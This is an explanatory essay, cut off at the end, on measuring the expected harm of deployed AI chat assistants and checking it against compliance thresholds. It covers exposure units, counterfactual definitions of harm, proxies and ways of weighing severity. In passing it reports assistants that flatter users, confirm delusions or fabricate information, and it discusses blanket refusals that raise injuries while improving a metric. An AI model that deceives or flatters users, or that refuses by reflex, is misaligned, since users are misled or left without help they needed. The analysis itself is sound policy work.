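# Measuring expected harm from deployed AI models and checking it against compliance thresholds

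## What an expected-harm metric is and what a compliance threshold does

Companies now run AI models for very large numbers of people, and some of that use causes harm, such as when a user loses money by following wrong advice or a reply reveals somebody's home address. With enough users, the number of such cases will not be zero, so someone, usually the operator or a regulator, has to decide how much harm is acceptable. An expected-harm metric is an estimate of the average harm that the system causes per unit of use. A compliance threshold is the highest value of that metric that the operator or regulator will accept, and they choose it before they see the result.

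Older industries have used risk thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation rule under which the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

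Early AI rules set no numerical limits. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) contrasted them with US law on refrigerators, which sets a maximum energy use in kilowatt hours a year. The AI proposals of the time instead asked developers to follow and document certain procedures. New York City's law on AI in hiring, for instance, required an outside audit for bias but set no figure at which a system fails.

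### The terms and the formula

A *harm event* is one occurrence of a defined kind of harm, or of a behaviour counted in its place. For example, an operator that can't see what users do after a reply might count replies that break a safety policy. A *harm class* is a category of harm events that the operator counts separately, such as disclosure of personal data. An *exposure* is one unit of use, such as a message, a conversation, a week of one person's use, or a mile driven by a self-driving car. The *harm rate*, or prevalence, is the number of harm events divided by the number of exposures. *Severity* is how bad one event is, measured in money, in health units or on an ordered scale.

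*Expected harm* puts these together. For each class, multiply the harm rate r by the average severity s, then add up the classes:

expected harm per exposure = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + rₖsₖ

The total for a month or a year is this figure times the number of exposures in that time. "Expected" here means a long-run average, as it does in statistics.

Insurers have long used the same arithmetic. McClenahan's *Ratemaking* (2001), a textbook chapter for actuaries, gives the example of an insurer with 814 claims over 32,458 car-years (a car-year is one car insured for twelve months), or 25.08 claims per 1,000 car-years. Multiplying claims per car-year by the average loss per claim gives the "pure premium", the average loss per car-year. The number of claims cancels out, so an insurer with complete records could simply divide total losses by total car-years. The operator of an AI system rarely has complete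 records. It may know from its logs how often a bad reply occurs but need another source to learn how much loss such a reply causes, in which case it has to estimate rate and severity separately. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, computes expected loss as severity times probability times usage, and its discussion of probability anticipates actuarial tables that the industry has yet to develop.

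The formula varies by problem. For misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attack attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success. It then subtracts a baseline, the harm that the same kind of attack would cause without AI, and sums the results over the kinds of attack. Apart from the baseline, the structure is the same, with attempts as the exposures.

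Much AI safety testing measures much less than this formula requires. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. A test's failure rate also differs from a harm rate, because test designers do not pick prompts in the proportions in which real users send them. Yu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of such requests in real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in real traffic, so the corrected figures are about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000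 for hate.

### Choosing what to count over

McClenahan's advice on exposure units applies to AI with little change. The unit should track the potential for loss, respond when that potential changes, and be something the insurer can determine. For product liability, the best unit might be the number of products in use, but that number is generally impossible to find out. An AI operator can measure use more easily because its servers log every message.

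An expected-harm metric has to use one unit, such as users or messages, and the choice changes the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. The first figure is about three times the second, though the two definitions differ slightly and both describe the user's state, not harm done by the model.

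For AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, the unit also matters because the chance of harm per task rises with the number of steps. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts from the chance q of a harmful action at each step. The chance of at least one harmful action in a task of T steps is then 1 − (1 − q)^T. If q is 1 in 10,000 (an illustrative value), the chance is about 1% for a task of 100 steps and about 2% for a task of 200 steps, even though each step is equally risky in both tasks.

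A count of harm events can mislead without a count of exposures. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many conversations Americans have with chatbots each year seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encourages the harm or fails to discourage it. These failures rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but total conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. The failure counts and rates are probably much too high because they rely on OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. The example still shows that total harm can grow while each use becomes safer. An operator therefore needs a threshold on the total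 to limit the burden on society, and the rate to tell whether the product is improving.

### An invented assistant

The worked example from here on is a fictional general-purpose chat assistant, and all its figures are invented. It has 10 million conversations a month, and each conversation is one exposure. Its operator counts three harm classes: money that users lose through wrong advice, disclosure of personal data, and unsafe replies to users at risk of suicide.

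If 3 in every 10,000 conversations lead to a financial loss, and the average loss is 40 dollars, the expected financial harm is 0.0003 × 40 = 0.012 dollars, or 1.2 cents, per conversation. At 10 million conversations a month, that adds up to 3,000 harm events and 120,000 dollars in losses each month.

The 1.2 cents is an average, and in 9,997 conversations out of 10,000 the user loses nothing. Three losses per million conversations at 4,000 dollars each would give the same average, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the losses are many and small or few and ruinous. It also covers only one of the three classes of harm. The operator can count disclosures and unsafe replies too, but they don't come with a dollar value, and some people would refuse to assign them one.

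### The four parts of a compliance condition

Suppose the operator announces that the assistant's rate of unsafe replies to users at risk of suicide is below 1 in 100,000. Nobody can check this yet, because the operator has specified only the threshold. A checkable rule, or *compliance condition*, specifies the quantity, the threshold, the period and the required statistical confidence.

The quantity is unspecified because the rate could be per reply or per conversation, and could cover all use or only the use where the danger exists. At an average of ten replies per conversation, the assistant gives 100 million replies a month, and a per-reply limit would allow 1,000 unsafe ones. A per-conversation limit would allow 100 conversations with an unsafe reply. If the operator meant only conversations with users at risk, and there are 5,000 of those a month, the limit would allow one unsafe conversation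 every twenty months. Mengesha and colleagues propose a fixed form of question to make these choices explicit: among which subjects, given which opportunity for harm, how many events of which kind occur in what timeframe. The method of measurement is also part of the quantity. Piorkowski and colleagues ask that a risk metric keep the same value as long as the system does not change, whoever measures it. OpenAI says its own estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. Under a loosely worded condition, such a change could turn a pass into a failure even if the model stayed the same.

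A threshold has to be an absolute number. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which classifies the ways companies fall short of the EU's AI Act, has an entry for "threshold underspecification". It covers companies that measure a metric but set no formal limit for it, promise only to be "better than baseline", or set a limit for the model but not for the system around it.

The averaging period matters because a long average can hide a short bad stretch. Suppose the assistant has 0.5 unsafe conversations per 100,000 for eleven months and 5 per 100,000 for one month, perhaps after a faulty update. With equal traffic each month, the yearly average is 0.875, which is within the limit, although the rate in the bad month was five times the limit. The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, heard a dispute of this kind in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Costle* (1981). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)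 had limited the average concentration of sulphur oxides in the air over 24 hours, and authorities had generally measured from midnight to midnight. In 1979 the agency tried to require running averages, so that any 24 consecutive hours would count. Industrial firms objected that this made the limit stricter. In practice it did, because a peak from noon to noon can break the limit under a running average but meet it when midnight splits the peak between two days. The court read the standard as allowing either method, and sent the rule back because the agency had not properly published the change.

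The compliance condition needs a confidence level because the operator usually inspects only a sample of conversations. Suppose the permitted rate of unsafe replies is 1 in 100,000, and reviewers find none in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations. An assistant with exactly the permitted rate would produce this result about 37% of the time, and one with twice that rate would do so about 14% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the rate is below the limit. The condition therefore has to state the acceptable probability of passing a system that exceeds the limit.

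Air-quality law shows what a carefully specified limit looks like. The Federal Register (2015) notice of the agency's ozone rule names four elements of a standard: indicator, averaging time, form and level. In EPA's *NAAQS Table*, the list of limits in force, the health standard for sulphur dioxide is 75 parts per billion over one hour, and its form is the 99th percentile of the daily one-hour maximums, averaged over three years. The indicator and the form together correspond to the quantity. The table has no entry for confidence, which a harm rate from a sample cannot do without. A full condition for the assistant might read: in each calendar month, at most 1 in 100,000 of all conversations contains an unsafe reply to a user at risk of suicide, and a system above that rate has no more than a 5% chance of passing the check. (What counts as unsafe, and how often the people or models that label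 replies get it wrong, would need an annex.)

Once the condition is in writing, the usual response to a result above the threshold, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, is for the company to add safeguards and estimate the risk again before it goes ahead. They also point out that companies have strong incentives to decide, in hindsight, that whatever risk they measured is acceptable. Setting the limit in advance prevents this, but it also gives a company more reason to look for a method that yields a lower estimate, because it cannot move the limit.

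### Limits on an output, a system or a capability

People use the word "limit" for rules at three levels. An output limit applies to a single reply, as when a filter checks each reply before it is sent and blocks it or lets it through. A system limit applies to the average over all use, with safeguards included. A capability limit applies to what the model could do for a capable and determined user, whether or not anyone has asked for it yet. Even if a filter stops 99 of every 100 unsafe replies, the system can still exceed its system limit if the model produces enough of them.

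For the worst dangers, developers of the most advanced models mostly set capability thresholds, which do not translate easily into expected harm. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

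Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability limits for now and use risk limits to help decide where to set them, because estimates of risk from advanced AI are still highly unreliable. That reason is strong for biological attacks, where there are no past cases to count, but much weaker for an assistant with 3,000 financial losses a month, where the operator has plenty of events to learn from. Expected harm is a property of the whole system in use, which is the main subject here.

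### The order of the work

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence in risk management, where safety standards define risk as the probability and severity of harm. An organisation first sets its scope and its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies what could go wrong, analyses likelihood and consequences, compares the result with the criteria, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. It cannot set an expected-harm threshold in cents per conversation at the outset, because it must first decide which harms count and how to weigh them. It should still set the threshold before anyone relies on the estimate to defend the system. Each step involves both measurement problems and value judgements, and more data may resolve the measurement problems but will not settle the value judgements.

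| Step | Judgement of value | Problem of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Define harm | Which harms count, and compared with what alternative | Finding something observable that tracks the harm |
| Weigh severity | How much worse one harm is than another | Learning what happened to the user afterwards |
| Estimate the rate | Whether to err towards overcounting or undercounting | Labelling errors, and events too rare for a sample |
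| Choose the limit | How much harm the benefits justify | Uncertain estimates of both harm and benefit |
| Test the system | Whether it is worse to pass a bad system or fail a good one | Sample size, and changes in the model or its users |
| Audit the result | How much the operator must disclose, and to whom | Confirming that the data are complete and the method unchanged |

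## Deciding what counts as harm and compared with what

The invented assistant's operator counts 3,000 financial losses a month. Some of the users affected would have lost the money anyway, because they had already settled on a bad investment and the assistant only agreed. Whether their losses belong in the harm rate depends on how the operator defines harm, and most definitions involve comparing what happened with something that did not.

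### Worse off than otherwise

Under the *counterfactual comparative account*, the definition with the widest support among philosophers, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it and benefits her if she would have been worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this definition into a formula. Because "without it" is ambiguous, the formula requires the analyst to name a *default action*, which is what would have happened instead. For a drug the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be the standard treatment.

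Write a for the action taken, ā for the default action, x for the circumstances, y for the actual outcome, y\* for an outcome under the default, and U for how well off the person is. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* under ā | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the outcomes that the default might have produced. Each possible loss counts in proportion to its probability, given what actually happened. The "max" puts a zero wherever the person did better than she would have under the default, so one user's gain cannot cancel another user's loss. Averaging h over the possible outcomes of an action gives its expected harm.

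In a medical example from Richens and colleagues, two treatments have the same survival rate, but the formula assigns them different amounts of harm. Half of patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive with either treatment. Treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. It also saves 40%, compared with 30% for treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average outcome, and here both treatments raise survival by 30 points (30 − 0 and 40 − 10).

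A metric built on average outcomes measures only benefits minus harms, and a larger trial would not separate the two. No patient both takes a drug and goes without it, so a trial can measure the survival rate in each group but not how many of the treated patients who died would have lived without the drug. If 80% survive with the drug and 50% without it, the share of patients it harms could be anything from 0 to 20%. To narrow that range, the analyst needs a causal model, such as one in which the drug cannot kill. Similarly, an experiment that gave an AI assistant to a random half of a population would estimate only its benefits minus its harms.

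### A rival definition

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm without a default action. Its definition has two main conditions. The person must end up below a *default utility*, a level of well-being that serves as the reference point in her situation, and the action, rather than some alternative, must have caused this outcome rather than a better one. "Caused" is meant in the technical sense of *actual causation*. To test for it, the analyst imagines the alternative action, possibly while holding some other facts as they really were, and checks whether the outcome changes.

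Using their own definition of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate in *Quantifying Harm* that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and colleagues' definition gives 0% and 10%. Beckers and colleagues count every death after treatment 2 as harm, because the drug killed the patient before the disease could. Treatment 1 kills nobody, but 20% of patients die after it, and four in five of those would have lived on treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default because treatments this effective exist.

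They object to "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. Their own method does count withholding both drugs as harm. If a patient's responses to the three options are independent, as they assume, it harms 46% of patients, because half die untreated and 92% of those would have lived on at least one of the drugs.

Actual causation also gives awkward results. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper shoots the soldier because no rescue comes, and a second would have shot him if the officer had swum out. The soldier dies either way, but an analyst who holds fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire will conclude that a rescue would have saved the soldier, and therefore that the officer harmed him.

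### Preemption and failure to benefit

Suppose the assistant gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine, and she would otherwise have found the same wrong dose on a forum. On the simple comparative account, the reply did not harm her because she is no worse off than she would have been without it. Most people's intuition is that it did harm her. Philosophers call this *preemption*. Beckers and colleagues use the example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. Under their definition, the heart attack harms him because he would have lived without it if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him.

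Richens and colleagues handle such cases by leaving out a causal path. For the wrong dose, they would compare the reply with a world in which the assistant stays silent and the forum doesn't supply the dose either. The analyst chooses which paths to leave out, and Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the analyst tailor the result. An operator faces the same choice when it defines harm. An injury from a dose that the forum would also have supplied counts if the definition covers every injury the assistant's replies bring about, but not if it covers only injuries that would not have happened without the assistant.

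The comparative account can also classify too much as harm. If a man considers giving a friend some golf clubs but keeps them, the friend is worse off than he would have been with the gift, but the man has only failed to benefit him. Under both definitions, this is not harm if the default is "no clubs". If the friend has already paid for the clubs in a shop, the default is that he gets them, so a clerk who withholds them harms him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a waiter who gets no tip. He is harmed in the United States, where he can normally count on a tip, but not in a European country without that custom. The causes and effects are identical in the two cases, so whether he is harmed depends on what he could expect. Neither definition includes a general method for choosing the default.

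### What the baseline does to the count

For a deployed system, the default is the *baseline*, the situation the operator compares it with. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations a month, users ask the invented assistant whether they can safely take two medicines together. It sometimes gets this wrong, and 30 of the users are injured. The table compares the assistant with three baselines, and all its figures are invented.

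| Baseline | Injuries under the baseline | Injured only with the assistant (harm) | Injured only under the baseline (benefit) | Net effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 50 | 10 | 30 | 20 fewer injuries |
| Web search | 30 | 15 | 15 | No change |
| Nurse | 10 | 24 | 4 | 20 more injuries |

The replies are the same in every row, but the number of users harmed ranges from 10 to 24 and the net effect changes sign. As in the medical example, the averages in the web-search row are equal, although 15 people were hurt because they used the assistant and another 15 escaped injury because they used it. People in medicine disagree about whether the harms should count for more. According to Beckers and colleagues, Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl argue for giving harm extra weight. The weighting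 can matter a good deal. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%.

A real operator would not have the data in the two middle columns. It might learn of the 30 injuries and estimate the baseline total from a study, but with web search as the baseline, the harm could still be anywhere from 0 to 30. The plain count of 30 is an upper limit under every baseline, because it includes everyone injured by a wrong answer. An operator that wants to avoid arguments about baselines can therefore set its threshold on the plain count, if it is willing to count as its own some injuries that would have happened anyway.

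If there is a baseline, the natural choice is whatever the model's users would otherwise do, which will be a mixture. Say 60% would search the web, 30% would go without an answer and 10% would call a nurse. If these groups are otherwise alike, the harm is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 24 = 14.4 users per 10,000 conversations.

What users would do can differ from what they may fairly expect, though. An operator that advertises its assistant as a substitute for a nurse is in the same position as the clerk in the golf shop, so the nurse is the right comparison even if few users would have called one. Beckers and colleagues imagine a dispute over a system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall, but misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have found. The patient's family compares the outcome with a human reading. The hospital replies that using the system is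 the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

The hospital's argument points to a baseline that an operator should avoid, which is its own normal practice. Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, the default action never causes harm, because the comparison is between the action and itself. Beckers and colleagues press this against them with a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the default in that case should be no treatment, because the question concerns the effect of the drug and not the doctor's conduct. By the same reasoning, an operator cannot clear a model by comparing it with the way the model usually behaves. (Some developers also use a baseline to decide how much added risk to accept, which is a separate matter from defining harm.)

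### Harm by refusal

If the assistant starts refusing all 10,000 questions about medicines and the users go without an answer, bad replies fall to zero but injuries rise from 30 to 50. A metric that counts bad replies would show a perfect score. The same is true of the corrected rates that Yu and colleagues computed for Claude 3 Haiku, since a model that refused everything would score zero.

Using "no answer" as the baseline also hides harm from refusals. A refusal is then the default action, so its harm is zero whatever happens to the user next. To count that harm, the operator has to compare refusal with something better than silence, such as a web search or a nurse's advice, or set a default utility that reflects what a user in that situation may expect.

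Harmful refusals need a separate harm class, because a refusal breaks no rule about content. A workable harm event might be a refusal to answer a question that a competent adviser would have answered, where the lack of an answer could endanger the user's health or money. The class should exclude refusals that merely fail to benefit the user, such as declining to recommend a restaurant. It should also exclude refusals to give instructions for making a poison, since the user has no claim to them. Refusing to tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance does count. The log ends with the refusal, so it does not record what the user did next.

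### From the injury back to the policy

Operators can't directly observe most harm, so they count *proxies*, observable things that stand in for the injury. The injury follows from something the user did, which follows from a model's reply, which may or may not have broken a written policy. Each step back from the injury is easier to observe but provides less information about injuries.

Suppose that, in the earlier invented example with 30 injuries, graders find 1,000 replies that break the assistant's policy on medicines, most of them because a required warning is missing. Of these replies, 200 contain dangerous advice, 60 users follow it, and 6 of those users are injured. The other 24 injuries come after replies that broke no rule, such as a confident answer that included the warning but relied on outdated information. Removing all 1,000 breaches would prevent at most 6 of the 30 injuries.

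A proxy can still be useful when its ratio to the injury is known and constant. Once an operator has a limit to meet, however, it will change the model to reduce the proxy, and the easiest change may not reduce injuries. For example, adding the missing warning to a reply makes it compliant even if the advice is as dangerous as before.

### A large measurement of potential harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a proxy for a harm that is unusually hard to observe. They studied 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service of the AI company Anthropic. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values or show what she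 did after the conversation, so they mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results. They rated three kinds of potential from none to severe.

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Flattery, or a minor error left uncorrected | Support for questionable beliefs, or biased information | Confirmation of delusions, or fabricated information |
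| Value judgement distortion | The user sometimes asks for an opinion on values but keeps authority | The user regularly relies on the AI to say what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Action distortion | The user asks for input on minor decisions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

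A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development.

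The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but none of actual value judgement distortion. The search also covered moderate cases, so dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% rate of severe cases does not give the share of severe cases that ended in harm. The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds because many users never come back to report a regret. That is plausible, but at rates this low, a few false positives per 10,000 conversations could make the estimates too high, and an operator would have to correct for grader error before relying on them.

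In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those that the classifier flagged as having moderate or severe potential for reality, value judgement or action distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations with signs of actual reality distortion also scored above average. Those with signs of actual value judgement or action distortion scored well below average, probably because the signs were often expressions of regret. So users marked down harm they had noticed, but those who had come to believe something false were, if anything, more satisfied. This evidence is limited because people who rate conversations are not typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. It is still a good reason not to use satisfaction or a lack of complaints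 as a proxy for safety.

The share of flagged conversations in the rated sample rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute the rise to any one cause, because the models, the users and people's willingness to confide in an AI may all have changed.

The study's largest gap for an expected-harm metric is that it has no baseline. Without Claude, a user who believes that his neighbours are spying on him might have found agreement on a forum, or he might have told a friend who talked him out of it. The 0.076% figure is the prevalence of a risky kind of conversation, and estimating the harm attributable to Claude would require other evidence. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials, among other methods. Trials would help, but as in the medical example, they would estimate harm net of benefit.

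### Tests for a definition before counting starts

A grader must be able to apply a harm definition using records the operator holds. The invented assistant's class of financial losses fails this test because the loss happens in a bank account the operator cannot see. The definition "a reply that recommends a specific investment and misstates its fees or risks" passes. Disclosure of personal data mostly passes, although a grader may have to check whether an address in a reply is real and private.

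The definition of harm also has to be stable between graders. When harm is rare, graders can agree on nearly all conversations but disagree about most of the ones flagged as harmful. Suppose two graders each flag 10 of the same 1,000 conversations, but only 5 are the same. They agree on 990 conversations, or 99%, but on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them flagged. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A grader who always answered "mild" would be within one level of the truth on everything except the severe cases, and the study's headline figure depends on the line between moderate and severe. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

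Finally, the definition needs evidence linking it to outcomes. Sharma and colleagues found that among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, signs of actual disempowerment were more common where the user also seemed vulnerable or strongly attached to the AI. This gives their scheme some support, but both ratings come from the same transcripts, so a misleading transcript could distort both. Stronger evidence would come from contacting a random sample of users, with their consent, after both flagged and unflagged conversations, and asking what they did and what happened to them. In the medicines example, a large enough follow-up would show that most of the injuries came after replies that broke no rule. The operator would then have to rewrite its definition of a harm event before counting anything, and repeat the follow-up whenever a new model version might have changed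 the ratio.

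## Weighing severity and combining different harms in one number

Suppose the operator of the invented assistant must choose between two versions. In every 100,000 conversations, version A causes 30 money losses and gives 1 unsafe reply to a user at risk of suicide, while version B causes 10 money losses and gives 2 such replies. Counting harm events is a poor way to choose between them. B has fewer, 12 against 31, but the count gives a 40-dollar loss the same weight as a reply that might contribute to a death. The expected-harm formula multiplies each harm's rate by its severity and adds the results, so all the severities must be in the same unit.

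### Money

Financial losses can be measured in money, since the operator only has to find out how much each user lost (though 40 dollars matters more to a poor user than to a rich one). For deaths, economists use the *value of a statistical life*. A notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in the Federal Register (2026) describes it as what a person would pay for a small reduction in her own risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at 14.2 million dollars. If each of 100,000 people would pay 142 dollars to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 14.2 million dollars to prevent one expected death, without setting a price on any particular person's life.

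Agencies disagree about what money value to put on a life, and about whether to put a money value on health benefits at all. In its notice, the Commission withdrew guidance from 2024 that had valued the lives of minors at 26 million dollars, twice the adult figure. The Commission objected that the doubling relied on four survey studies, that the value would halve on a child's eighteenth birthday, and that the agency would appear to be inflating the benefits of its rules. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because it considered its past estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

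The Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* argues that the EPA will now ignore those benefits. The EPA replied, in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2026), that it can consider and value health effects without monetising them. That is possible in principle, but a benefit that isn't given a monetary value adds nothing to a monetary total, so it has to affect the decision in some other way, such as through a limit on deaths.

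Some harms have no obvious price. A person whose home address appears in a reply has lost some privacy, even if she never loses money over it. A user who hands his moral decisions to an assistant may be content, but he has given up some autonomy. An economist could ask people what they would pay to avoid these losses, but the answers would not reflect the view that a company has no right to buy someone's privacy or autonomy.

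### Health units

A *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, is one lost year of healthy life. Analysts multiply the years people spend ill or injured by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years people lose by dying early. If a user dies 40 years early, the loss is 40 DALYs. If a wrong dose leaves another user with a condition weighted 0.2 for six months, the loss is 0.1 DALYs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for safety engineers, mentions a simpler unit, "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries", which counts an injury as a fraction of a death.

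Health units such as disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) let an operator compare a death with an injury without putting a price on either. Using them requires following up on what happened to users, and they also contain value judgements. DALYs count the death of a 20-year-old as a greater loss than the death of an 80-year-old, whereas a uniform value of a statistical life counts the two equally. Financial losses and violations of privacy, dignity or autonomy count in health units only if they damage someone's health.

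### Ordered levels

An operator can also sort harms into levels, such as minor, moderate, serious and catastrophic. Graders need to agree only on which harms are worse, so the levels can cover harms to privacy and dignity as well as injuries. But the levels don't show how much worse one is than the next, so analysts cannot validly multiply or average them. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that any numbers attached to such levels are just placeholders for their names.

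Suppose an analyst rates frequency and severity on five levels each, labels the levels 1 to 5, and multiplies the two labels. A harm at frequency level 5 and severity level 1 scores 5, and ranks below a harm at frequency level 2 and severity level 3, which scores 6. If the analyst labels the same levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the scores become 16 and 8 and the order reverses, although the harms are the same. Krisper lists both sets of labels among the options in use. Average severity also depends on the labels. With the labels 1 to 5, one harm at level 1 and one at level 5 have the same average severity as two harms at level 3. With the doubling labels, the averages are 8.5 and 4.

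People multiply the levels anyway. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, cites a table in guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority in which a "remote" and "hazardous" event scores twice as high as an "improbable" and "major" one.

Adding levels is valid when they are logarithms of real quantities. The Ministry of Defence reproduces a shipping scheme in which the analyst adds a frequency index to a severity index, and the sum approximates the logarithm of the risk. If each step on both scales is a tenfold increase, adding the indices is equivalent to multiplying frequency by severity. The analyst still can't add the risk indices of different harms to get a total. Two risks that each have an index of 6 combine into a risk twice as large, which has an index of about 6.3, not 12.

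### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid with bands of frequency along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. Very different risks can fall in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

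Krisper retells an example from Cox and his colleagues that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another releases ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band. An ounce is a negligible spill, so an analyst would rate the small leak medium and the large one high. But the small leak happens 840 times a week and releases 52.5 pounds in that time, more than five times as much as the large one.

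The errors can be systematic when common harms are mild and rare harms are severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example of a matrix with two bands on each axis. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5, and they always add up to 0.75. A harm with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.1 is rated medium because it is high on one scale and low on the other, and its risk is 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065. A harm with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low because it is low on both, but its risk is 0.14. In this example every medium harm has a smaller risk than every low one, so setting priorities at random would be better than using the matrix.

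Better-chosen bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a line of equal risk slopes downwards across the grid, so it can never match the horizontal and vertical edges of the cells. Cox derived rules for colouring the cells so that every risk in the top category exceeds every risk in the bottom one. Under these rules, a top cell and a bottom cell can't share an edge, so the matrix needs at least three colours. The middle category can still overlap with both of the others.

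It is less clear how often reversals happen in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. The more severe infections were much rarer, which is the condition Cox warned about, but the ratings agreed with the calculated risks. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. I would not put much weight on the agreement, though, because

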